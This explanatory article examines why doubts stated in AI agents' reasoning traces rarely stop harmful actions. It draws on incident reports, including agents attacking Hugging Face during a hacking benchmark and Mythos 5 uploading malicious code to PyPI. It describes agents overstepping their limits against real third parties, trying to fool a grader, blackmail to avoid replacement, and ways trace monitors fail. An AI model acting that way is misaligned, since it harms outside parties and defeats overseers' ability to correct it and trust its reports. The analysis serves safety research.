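# Why an AI agent's stated doubts do not reliably stop it from acting

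## What are a reasoning trace and a stated doubt?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, a surrounding program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Many agents write text for themselves before each answer or action. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The trace exists mainly because models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, but people and other programs can also read it for signs of trouble.

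A reasoning trace sometimes contains an objection. The model writes that a server may belong to a real company, or that nobody authorised the step it is about to take, and then takes the step anyway. This pattern has had real consequences, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the upload of a malicious software package by Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model.

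When an agent writes "I should not do this" and then does it, the first question is where in the agent's loop that sentence appears and what, if anything, takes it as input. The same behavior in a person is usually explained by weak will or bad faith, but an agent may or may not have anything those terms describe.

### One turn of an agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and its permissions, and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as tokens (word fragments in numerical form) and produces new tokens one at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the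 text so far.

The model first generates reasoning, perhaps a line about needing to see the file. Then it generates a tool call, here a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the reasoning, the call and the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which ends the turn. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. When the text nears the limit of what the model can take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

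When a model writes a doubt in its reasoning, such as "This file may belong to another team," the sentence is added to the prompt, and the tokens of the later tool call depend on it. If *a* is the action, *c* the context before the doubt, *d* the doubt and *d′* whatever else the model might have written there, the model draws its next step from P(*a* | *c*, *d*) instead of P(*a* | *c*, *d′*). If the two probabilities differ, the doubt has changed the odds of the action. They may differ a lot, or hardly at all, and nothing in the calculation requires the doubt to prevent the action.

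Researchers estimate such differences by resampling. They re-run a model many times from a chosen point in a transcript, which they may have edited, and count how often each outcome follows. They then estimate a sentence's effect by comparing the counts with and without it.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used the method on fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences into the trace that expressed doubt, ethical concern, questioning and the like. Sentences handwritten by the researchers had effects close to zero, but sentences the model had produced at that point in a re-run had larger effects, and for some targets they removed the behaviour entirely. So a doubt can have a large effect, at least when the model would plausibly have written it there.

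The loop has no part that stops the run when a doubt appears. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a manual page for developers, lists the seven reasons the company's interface can give for the end of a response: the model finished, hit a length limit, reached a stop sequence set by the developer, called a tool, refused, or filled its context window, or a loop of server-side tools paused. None of these concerns the content of the trace. If a model writes "this is probably out of scope" and then calls a tool, the stop reason is the tool call, and the page's advice is to run the tool and return the result. The page's sample loop does this with no step in between.

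It is only sample code, and developers can add to it. Codex has a sandbox, which restricts what commands can access, and rules about when to ask the user for approval. But these apply to the command regardless of what the model wrote before it. Bolin also notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. A doubt can therefore stop an action in two ways. Either the model goes on to write something other than the action, or someone has built a component that reads the trace and blocks the call.

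### Four kinds of doubt

A stated doubt is a sentence in the reasoning trace, before an action, that questions whether the action will have real effects or whether it is permitted, ethical or wise. An invented case gives an example of each kind of doubt. An agent has been asked to investigate why the nightly backup of a clinic's test server fails. In another team's folder, it finds a password that would let it into a second machine.

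A factual doubt is about what the agent is dealing with: "This address might be the live booking system and not the test copy." A permission doubt is about which systems and methods the task authorises the agent to use: "The request was about the backup script. Nobody mentioned this password." An ethical doubt would remain even if the system's owner had given permission: "These are patients' records, and the patients never agreed to this." A prudential doubt is about whether the step will work or break something: "If both machines share a disk, clearing this folder could take the bookings down too."

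The distinctions matter because different things would settle each doubt. The agent can look up the address, reread its instructions or ask the user about the password, and check the disk before it deletes anything. No tool call will settle the question about the patients, though the agent can leave the records alone. How the agent resolves the factual doubt also affects the others. If it wrongly concludes that the booking system is a simulation, it will believe there are no patients to wrong and no live service to break. One sentence can also express several doubts, as "I'm not sure I should touch this" may.

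### Refusals, hedges and confessions

A model that states a doubt may still take the action, whereas a model that refuses does not. Software can also detect a refusal. In Anthropic's interface, safety classifiers (programs that screen for particular categories of content) can end a response with the stop reason "refusal", and Anthropic calls checking for that value the simplest way to detect that a model has declined a request. A model can also decline in ordinary words, in which case the response ends without a tool call. If a model states a doubt and then calls a tool, software receives no separate signal of the doubt.

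A stated doubt is about an action. Hedging is much more common and mostly harmless, and words like "maybe" and "wait" often express uncertainty about the reasoning itself, as in "Wait, 17 times 6 is 102." *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which sentences in a trace matter, puts such sentences in a category called "uncertainty management", separate from categories such as plan generation and fact retrieval. When the model regenerated a trace from one of these sentences, it usually wrote another of the same category in its place, whereas it replaced plans with a wider variety of sentences. This suggests that much hedging simply comes with the reasoning around it. Searching for the word "maybe" would return many sentences about arithmetic and miss "Nobody asked for this", which states a doubt without a hedging word.

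Confessions are the easiest to mistake for doubts, and the PocketOS case shows why. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, which draws on posts by the founder, Jeremy Crane, reports that the agent hit a credential mismatch and responded by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. It used an access route unrelated to its task. The volume held the production database and the latest backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. The most recent backup the company could recover was three months old.

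Crane then asked the agent to explain itself. It replied with a list of the rules it had broken, which included "I guessed instead of verifying, I ran a destructive action without being asked". The reply got a lot of press attention, and it reads as if the agent had known better. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

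When the model wrote its list of violations, the loop had given it the conversation so far, the standing rules and, last, an angry user's question about why the data was gone. A model can write an accurate list from that material without having hesitated beforehand. The confession is good evidence that the model could compare its conduct with its rules once asked. Only a trace from before the deletion could show a doubt, and Crane published the reply and the command but no earlier reasoning. The agent also told him that it had not verified what the deletion would do, which if anything suggests that it may never have wondered.

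IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) quotes Guillaume Ross, an adviser to the security firm, who tells companies to treat written instructions to an agent as "suggestions, not hard rules". The loop explains why he is right. A rule in the prompt and a doubt in the trace both reach the model as text, and both work only by influencing what it generates next.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

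When an agent states a doubt in its reasoning trace and then acts anyway, the doubt may have reflected something in the model's computation that other considerations outweighed, or the sentence may never have had any effect on the action. We can't tell which from the sequence of doubt and action alone.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what produced the model's output. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as faithful only if the model's internal activity encodes the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. Experimenters often use a more indirect measure. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests whether reading the trace and answer for one question helps an observer predict the model's answer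 to a slightly altered one.

Monitorability is how well a particular reader of the trace can predict or detect a particular property of the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues also require the reader to beat a simple baseline on cases held back for testing, so that always guessing the most common answer earns no credit.

A reasoning trace can be faithful but not useful to a particular monitor, or the reverse. Suppose an agent deletes a folder belonging to the finance department, and a monitor checks for deletions outside the agent's scope. In one case, the trace follows a chain of file-system links and wrongly concludes that the folder is the agent's own. The trace is faithful because every step reflects the computation behind the deletion, but the monitor cannot follow the links and lets the deletion through. In another case, the trace reads, "This is finance's folder, but it only holds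 duplicates, so I'll delete it." The monitor flags it at once, even though the trace is unfaithful. The duplicates played no part in the decision, and the agent would have deleted any folder named in an earlier error message. The second trace is more useful for blocking the deletion, while the first is more useful for explaining it.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by looking inside the model, often with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) to detect a belief or an upcoming decision. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but a further experiment is needed to show that the model uses it.

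Li and colleagues tested something close to both halves of the folder example with real models. They had the model DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in code. Probes could detect from its activations whether the trace contained steps such as naming a vulnerability, although classifiers that used only the text did about as well. The researchers then suppressed the direction that the probe had found in the activations. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is weak evidence that the stated step was connected to the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models also graded the analyses. Although it was given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference solution, it gave the exact grade in only 42% of cases, while grading everything "correct" would have scored 53%.

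In their other study, a prompt falsely claimed that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A monitor picked out the swayed answers in 22 of 22 cases, but seven attempts to find a compact place inside the model where the false claim took effect all failed. A rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the perfect score overstates how informative the trace was. Neither study proves that a trace is faithful or unfaithful, but they show that a monitor's score, high or low, is a poor guide to faithfulness.

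The choice of property matters just as much. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, separate three properties a monitor might look for: the outcome (what the model does), the process (which steps it took) and the influence (why it did it). To test for influence, they vary one detail of the prompt. If a model gives a certain diagnosis in 60% of runs with the detail and 45% without it, then at least (60 − 45)/60, or a quarter, of the diagnoses made with the detail present depend on it. Monitorable traces for those diagnoses should mention the detail's influence at least that often. If only 5% of them do, the score is 5/25, or 0.2.

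On a hard medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the model's correct answers, but the traces almost never mentioned it. The model had almost no chance of reaching these answers without a trace, so the trace was not just written to fit an answer it had already settled on. Even a trace that the model needs can therefore omit something that influenced its answer. For the same reason, a trace may not show whether a stated doubt influenced an agent's decision, which is a separate question from whether the agent went on to act.

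## What happens when an agent knows an action is out of bounds?

Whether an agent acted after writing a doubt is easier to establish than why it did, because its actions are on record. The record of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is very large, and OpenAI let three outside researchers study it. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, all of which included the agents' raw reasoning. METR was not paid, but OpenAI provided free use of its models for the analysis and could remove non-public information from the published text.

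Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents often described their actions as outside their task and sometimes questioned whether those actions were ethical, but these objections rarely changed what they did. Some of the evidence comes from the whole set of transcripts and some from thirty or fewer, which limits how far the finding generalizes.

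### How a hacking test became an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent received software with a known flaw and had to extract a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The agents were told that they could use only the specified flaw and that any other route would count as a failure. But the benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of the targets are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw cannot be used to extract the flag.

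OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded the only data the flaw could reach. It had noticed that other agents were installing software from the same internal server and that it could create folders there, so it used a folder name to ask them for ideas. About 1,200 agents found this improvised message board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose filters against cyber misuse OpenAI had switched off for the test.

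Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task, but they held back from submitting it. They had concluded from the paper that introduced ExploitGym that another AI model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong route. The agents spent days trying to fool this check, although as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check and the computed flag would have passed. They turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scoring worked.

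On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. Early the next morning it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server return unrelated data, and in the afternoon another agent ran its own code on the company's servers. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after the dataset trick worked.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents (58%) took part. Most of the others were evidently not on the board at the time, so they can't be counted as having declined. Participation is better measured among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. Over 90% of them quickly joined, though some may have contributed only briefly before moving on to other things.

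### What the agents wrote about scope

One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," which was a correct reading of its instructions. Another agent, in the investigators' paraphrase, asked itself whether a powerful step was ethical and in scope. Many of the examples are paraphrases because OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found many such remarks in the transcripts they checked for them, and no case in which an agent had decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Saying that such an agent "knew" the attack was out of bounds need only mean that it wrote a correct sentence about its permissions before it acted.

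One agent described something it had come across as a "massive real HF security breach artifact", so it almost certainly treated the company as real. A mistaken belief that the target was only a simulation therefore does not explain this conduct well. In cases like these, the agent was right to doubt that it had permission, and it went ahead without resolving that doubt.

In one trace, the agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It never withdrew the first statement or looked for a reading of the instructions that would permit the attack. It treated the impossibility of the task and the behavior of its peers as sufficient reason to continue.

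### The reasons they gave

Many agents had good reason to write that the task was impossible, but that does not justify attacking a third party. It would do so only if getting a passing score mattered more than everything else. Another agent reasoned similarly. It noted that its approach might produce the right flag without the specified flaw and, since the task might be impossible, decided to exploit some other infrastructure as a backup. Training that rewards finished tasks is an obvious possible cause, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

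The remark about peers is harder to interpret because the agents on the board did more than set a bad example. They assigned work to one another and had their own rules for shared equipment, with messages such as HOLD and VETO. Some agents came to treat the board as a source of permission. One that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that the board had placed no hold on them and did not prohibit their use outside Hugging Face, and it apparently concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. Another announced a risky step, said it would go ahead only if nobody vetoed it, and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Both agents raised the question of permission but accepted an answer, or silence, from other agents that had no authority over the systems concerned.

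Some agents may have taken the board's messages for instructions. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could have had this effect. But a count of motives suggests that this was not the main cause. An AI agent working for Wijk and colleagues classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and could assign each one several motives. Only 25 had joined because of a direct assignment or a division of labour, while 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other runs. Shared infrastructure or credentials came up in 66 cases, opportunistic exploration in 44, resetting the program the agents had to break into in 25, and helping peers in 21. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

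That last number is surprisingly low, given that the investigators list a general inclination to help peers among the main reasons agents joined. The two findings may be compatible, since any discovery about the scorer would have helped everyone on the board. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, for example, reasoned that old logs might contain something new and that it "can help broader ecosystem". But the investigators counted only the agents' motives for joining, which are not the same as their reasons for setting an objection aside, and there are only individual examples of those reasons.

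In one of the paraphrased examples, the agent had ethical reasons both for and against giving other agents a means of attack. It observed that its task did not tell it to help them, so the message board was risky. It also observed that they had deadlines of their own, so it might be unfair to keep a vulnerability to itself. An agent's reasons for overriding a doubt may sound as principled as the doubt.

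Appeals to the group also overcame doubts based on self-interest. Agents on the board wanted volunteers to shut down the programs they had to break into, in the hope that an easier version would load. A volunteer whose experiment failed would almost certainly fail its own task. One agent agreed and then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its commitment, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote "gut says don't throw away" about its remaining budget, then appealed to fairness and the value to the others, and ended with "We'll honor." The investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

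### Doubts that changed something

A doubt about its own chance of passing did stop one agent. It had set up a script to interfere with the scoring process and send information back to the board after the agent's run had ended. It later estimated that the script would help only in a remote case and might well ruin its result, so it wrote "Don't" and deleted the script minutes before submitting. Acting on this doubt served the agent's goal of passing, which usually counted against acting on doubts about scope.

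Doubts about ethics or permission had some effect in three other cases that Wijk and colleagues describe. In one, an agent noticed that someone, probably another agent, controlled a Hugging Face account and had uploaded malicious datasets to it. The agent called this malicious activity and refused to take any part. It may have refused partly because the attack was someone else's conduct rather than the next step in its own plan, though one case is not enough to tell.

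A second agent had obtained a key that would have let it reboot or delete machines running Hugging Face's service. It wrote that doing so was not part of its task and that it should hold off because of the "huge ethical risks" (in the investigators' paraphrase). As far as the investigators know, it never rebooted or deleted anything. The doubt made the attack less destructive, but the agent kept exploring and using credentials it had no right to use.

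In the third case, an agent realised that it could reach email credentials through a hacked computing environment belonging to another company's customer. It considered sending the owner of a private dataset a polite email to ask for access, but was unsure whether this was appropriate or would be social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to get past security. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as probably unwanted contact or social engineering, and advised getting the data through Hugging Face directly. The first agent complied.

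An agent named 38148C cast the veto. Apart from the capital letter, its name matches that of the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and built the first working exploit. Names on the board were not secure, and the investigators do not say that the two were the same agent, only that the one behind the veto had probably taken part in the attack. That agent still refused to let another write a courteous email to a stranger while a large intrusion was under way. Whatever led to the refusal did not work as a general rule against acting outside the task.

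### Nobody told a person

An agent that recognises a problem could also report it. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human to the hacking or cheating, or considered doing so. The search returned ten hits, of which three to six were real examples. In all of these, the agent briefly considered alerting someone but did not contact anyone.

According to the AI agent that analysed these cases, some of the agents did not regard reporting as their job. One found exposed credentials, asked itself whether it should report them and answered that this was not its task, though hundreds of other agents were exceeding their tasks at the time. Other agents saw no way to report. "We can notify? No user. Avoid use secrets," wrote the agent that had found the real security breach. Another, which had become confident that agents were using outside data without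 permission, decided to stop using the data, except perhaps for reading, and added that it could not report the matter externally. Agents that wrote remarks like these did not then look for a way to report.

A few agents posted their concerns on the message board instead. One found a private key in some logs, presumably exposed by another agent's actions, and posted an urgent call for containment. That was a sensible response to a leak, but the post's readers were mostly the agents behind the attack.

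Three to six cases out of about 1,300 is very few, even if the search missed several. This is also the most reliable finding about restraint, because the search covered every transcript and a message to a human would have been fairly easy to recognise. But it is weak evidence of how strong the agents' doubts were, since an agent can drop a plan without telling anybody.

### How often did a doubt stop an agent?

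Wijk and colleagues did not measure this. Their searches for signs that agents knew they were out of scope covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn at random from an early set of about 285 that OpenAI had assembled by searching for traces of the intrusion. An agent that encountered the attack, wrote an objection and returned to its own task would have been less likely to be in that set. The word "often" therefore describes a small sample that overrepresented agents that went ahead.

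The participation figures limit how often a doubt could have kept an agent out of the attack. Let *q* be the share of the 533 established agents that wrote a doubt about the attack before joining or staying out. Fewer than 10% stayed out. Even if all of them did so because of a doubt, the share of doubters kept out this way must be below 0.10/*q*. If half the agents wrote a doubt, that is fewer than one doubter in five. If only a tenth did, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. Nobody has measured *q*. The limit also applies only to doubts that prevented an agent from joining, because an agent that joined, had second thoughts and withdrew would still count as a participant.

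In any case, a rate would not show how the doubts affected the agents' actions. Resampling from the point just before each doubt could show this, but the investigators had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and its own researchers could not use it either. So the best evidence on whether these doubts had any effect is what the agents did next, as in the case of the email.

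The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the reading, and found that they were often unreliable and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent under review. Agents in the incident also tampered with the record of some tool calls, though a search for attempts to manipulate their written reasoning found none. Neither problem is likely to have reversed the main result, because the scale of participation is visible in the messages and Hugging Face's servers as well as in the traces, and the clearest admissions about scope are verbatim. It is uncertain how typical those admissions were.

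### A controlled version

The agents in the Hugging Face attack faced impossible tasks, a crowd of peers and days of work with no person present, all at once. An experiment can remove some of these conditions, and Anthropic ran one in 2025 on 16 leading models from several developers. According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, each model was assigned a harmless business goal at an imaginary company, where it could read sensitive information and send emails on its own. The researchers then presented it with either a plan to replace it with a newer version or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with its goal. Models from every developer engaged in harmful insider behaviour in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal.

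A blackmail scenario in the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, attracted the most attention. Willison quotes the set-up in his blog post *Agentic Misalignment*. Emails implied that the model would soon go offline and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an extramarital affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

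The blackmail scenario resembles an impossible ExploitGym task in that the model can no longer reach its goal by acceptable means, but an unacceptable one would work, and the model sometimes uses it. As described, though, the scenario has no message board and no peers that have already acted unacceptably. Peers may well have sped up the attack on Hugging Face, but models evidently can take a harmful step without them.

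The scenarios are contrived and the models date from 2025, so the results are not a reliable estimate of how often office assistants will blackmail anyone. Few real inboxes contain both a notice that the agent reading them will be replaced and material for blackmailing the person responsible. The experimenters had also closed off the innocent ways of reaching the goal, and a model might recognise such a plot and continue it as it would continue a story.

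The behaviour is harder to dismiss as a product of fiction here, because nobody scripted the message board or put Hugging Face into the benchmark as a temptation. The agents got there during a routine capability test that included impossible tasks by accident. But OpenAI had asked them to hack something and had switched off filters that would probably have blocked many of their actions, so neither case shows how often this would happen in ordinary use.

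### Evidence from other incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, excluding evaluations designed to elicit misbehaviour. METR found 18 of the cases in its own capability tests. Another 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. Companies supplied the remaining two anonymously.

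METR grades each case partly by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope. It also grades deception, and 25 cases involve both. Deception is indirect evidence that the agent knew about the boundary, because it would have little reason to hide a step the user would accept. However, the catalogue contains only agents that went ahead, and the cases from METR's own tests are the ones it found most interesting among more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. The catalogue can show that knowing overreach also occurs outside staged scenarios, but not how many agents noticed a boundary and kept to it.

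It is much less clear what the agents knew in an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation in late July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's statement that the attempts failed and, to the best of its knowledge, caused no real-world harm.

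According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, an agent researched the maintainer of an open-source project and created false accounts to give the impression of independent support. It also sent messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. Models in the incident appeared to reason about whether they were in a simulation or the real world, which is a factual doubt. AISI cannot tell when, if ever, the agent understood that the people were real.

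The agents' limits were also less explicit than in ExploitGym. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and, as the legal news service Out-Law reports, had not explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing there. An agent hardly needs a written rule to recognise that tricking strangers into running malicious code is wrong. But there is no known instruction that these agents restated correctly and then ignored, as the agent that wrote about the "target server" did.

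AISI also had only summaries of the agents' reasoning, which the model providers supply instead of the full text. It warns that these summaries may be less faithful than the original. A summary could omit a doubt the agent wrote, or make a passing question about simulation look like a settled belief.

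## How can an agent argue itself out of a correct doubt?

AISI had only summaries to work from, but Anthropic has published the full trace of another run in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems. Early in that run, the model wrote that its plan would be wrong if the internet it had reached was real. It was real, but the model talked itself out of the worry within a single step and continued for about 1,800 more steps.

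### From the doubt to the upload

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes an exercise in which Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. But Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercise, had misunderstood each other about the network, and the machines did have internet access. The model had been through its normal safety training but ran without the misuse filters that come with Anthropic's products.

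Anthropic's longer September study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), numbers the actions in the run from 0 to 1,881. Around action 30, the model reached the internet with credentials it had found in the exercise. Between actions 60 and 69, it decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and wait for the fictional company's computers to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, but finds it plausible that they did.

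At action 81 the model ran into PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it asked itself whether it was in a simulation. It reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real-world attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

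According to Anthropic, the model gave two grounds for this. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates on its connections, and the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the environment. Unfamiliar certificates could have been evidence of a simulation, since a simulated internet might well use home-made ones, but these were genuine. The date was correct. A model's training data ends before the model is used, so an accurate date will usually look wrong to it.

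The model never seriously reconsidered whether it was in an exercise. It tried one email provider after another to register with PyPI, then looked for a phone number to register an email address, then for money to pay for a phone number. These are odd things to need in an exercise, and Anthropic calls it negligent that the model ran no systematic test of where it was. The model treated each obstacle as part of the exercise. At action 233 it considered whether the environment offered simulated text-message services, and at action 396 whether the payment processor had a button for faking payments.

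Mythos 5 eventually found an email provider that PyPI accepted, and around action 1,400 it published three versions of the package. Fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that scan new packages for malware, but the model assumed the scanners were scripted actors in the exercise. One scanner leaked its owner's credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another one when the session timed out.

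The agents that attacked Hugging Face often acted despite objections they still held. Mythos 5 continued to judge that attacking the real PyPI would be wrong, but it changed its mind about whether its target was the real PyPI, and then it had nothing left to object to. From the trace, it looks as if the model would have stopped had it known the target was real, and Anthropic at first read it that way too.

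### Anthropic's two diagnoses

In July Anthropic judged the incidents, two of which involved other models (Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model), "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been misinformed. Their prompt stated that there was no internet, and hacking exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target would not by itself show a model that it had left the exercise. Anthropic therefore considered their belief that the real systems were simulated "arguably" reasonable. But it criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, which it thought would have tipped off a human participant, and said that the model had "convinced itself".

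Six weeks later Anthropic diagnosed two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively, in ways that favour continuing what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. A model can have either fault without the other. If it weighs the evidence fairly, concludes that there is a one-in-three chance of hurting somebody, and goes ahead, it is reckless but not biased. A biased model might acknowledge very few dangers but be quite cautious about those.

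The record of the run was much the same in both assessments, but Anthropic trusted the model's account of itself less in the second. The company conceded that it should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed", and blamed its wish to disclose quickly. It had started reading transcripts on 23 July, found the incidents the next day and published on the 30th. Over the following weeks it read the trace more closely, questioned the model at many points in the run, re-ran it on edited transcripts and examined its internal activations.

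Anthropic has kept parts of the July account. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended, and it found no attempt by Mythos 5 to conceal its actions or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. It also regards the biased reasoning as a more serious form of a known fault. In an earlier business simulation, Claude Fable 5 called price fixing unethical and then rationalised doing it.

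The July reading was surprising given Anthropic's earlier work. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analyses of its internals indicated it was aware of transgressing as it did so. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, citing the greater uncertainty the incidents had caused.

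### The same evidence without the history

Mythos 5 might have misread the signs because it could not tell a real system from an imitation. To check this, Anthropic took the tool outputs from the run and showed each one, alone, to a separate instance of the model, asking whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances labelled 79% of the outputs as probably real. In the original trace, the model had clearly labelled the incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question. (Three cases are 1% of roughly 300, so the comparison evidently covers a subset of the run's actions.)

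The ability to recognise a real system was clearly there. But the gap between 79% and 1% does not measure bias alone, because the fresh instances had not read a prompt saying that everything was simulated. A careful reasoner would take that statement into account. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the environment is real after seeing a piece of evidence *e* are

odds(real | *e*) = odds(real) × P(*e* | real) / P(*e* | simulated).

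The prompt lowers the first factor on the right. If the designers of the exercise were good at imitation, the ratio that follows is close to 1, so a page that looks real is only weak evidence that it is real. On this account, the fresh instances and the original could disagree about nearly every output and both be rational.

Evidence that the internet was real kept accumulating. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the prompt justified putting the chance of a real internet at only 1%, and that each sign of reality was just twice as likely on the real internet as in a good simulation. Seven independent signs would make a real internet more likely than not, and ten would bring the odds to about ten to one in its favour. The actual signs were not fully independent, since anyone who built a convincing email provider for the exercise might also have built convincing payment pages. They were therefore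 weaker evidence than these figures suggest, but over a run of this length they still deserved some weight. Mythos 5 gave them none, or took them as further evidence of effort by the designers, as when it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment."

A strong initial belief can excuse how the agent interpreted any one output, but it is a much weaker excuse for how the agent interpreted all of them.

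### Questions in the middle of the run

Anthropic also cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question from a human about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled the model's answers. Just after Mythos 5 had committed to the upload, around action 70, up to about 88% of answers acknowledged a possible real-world impact. The figure stayed near 60% until about action 170, then fell to around 15% by action 250. It was close to zero from about action 870 and was still close to zero when the package went online.

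So the model was most willing to admit the danger at about the time it chose the plan, and least willing once the danger had become real. Anthropic takes the early answers to suggest that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful. This is reasonable as long as "knowingly" includes knowing only that harm was possible, because admitting that an action might affect somebody is weaker than believing that it will.

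Only some of the change came from new evidence. Twice during the run, at about actions 870 and 1,690, a summary replaced the accumulated text. The acknowledgement rate dropped to near zero after the first replacement and jumped to about 40% after the second, before settling around 30%. Nothing about PyPI had changed either time. The model's statements about its situation depended heavily on which parts of its history were still in its context. Because the two shifts went in opposite directions, there is no simple rule for how a summary affects a doubt.

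The model also acknowledged possible harm more often, in 27% of answers rather than 13%, when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Immediately after a dangerous action, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, compared with 17% after other actions. Anthropic calls neither effect large, and the second is small enough to be chance. The model may play down its concerns when it expects a person to read them, which is how Anthropic interprets the private-note result. But Anthropic also found that answers generally shifted with the wording of questions, and a request for a private note may invite more speculation.

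When the model had admitted some chance of real-world harm, often with a hedge such as "10% chance", Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model took back the admission and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

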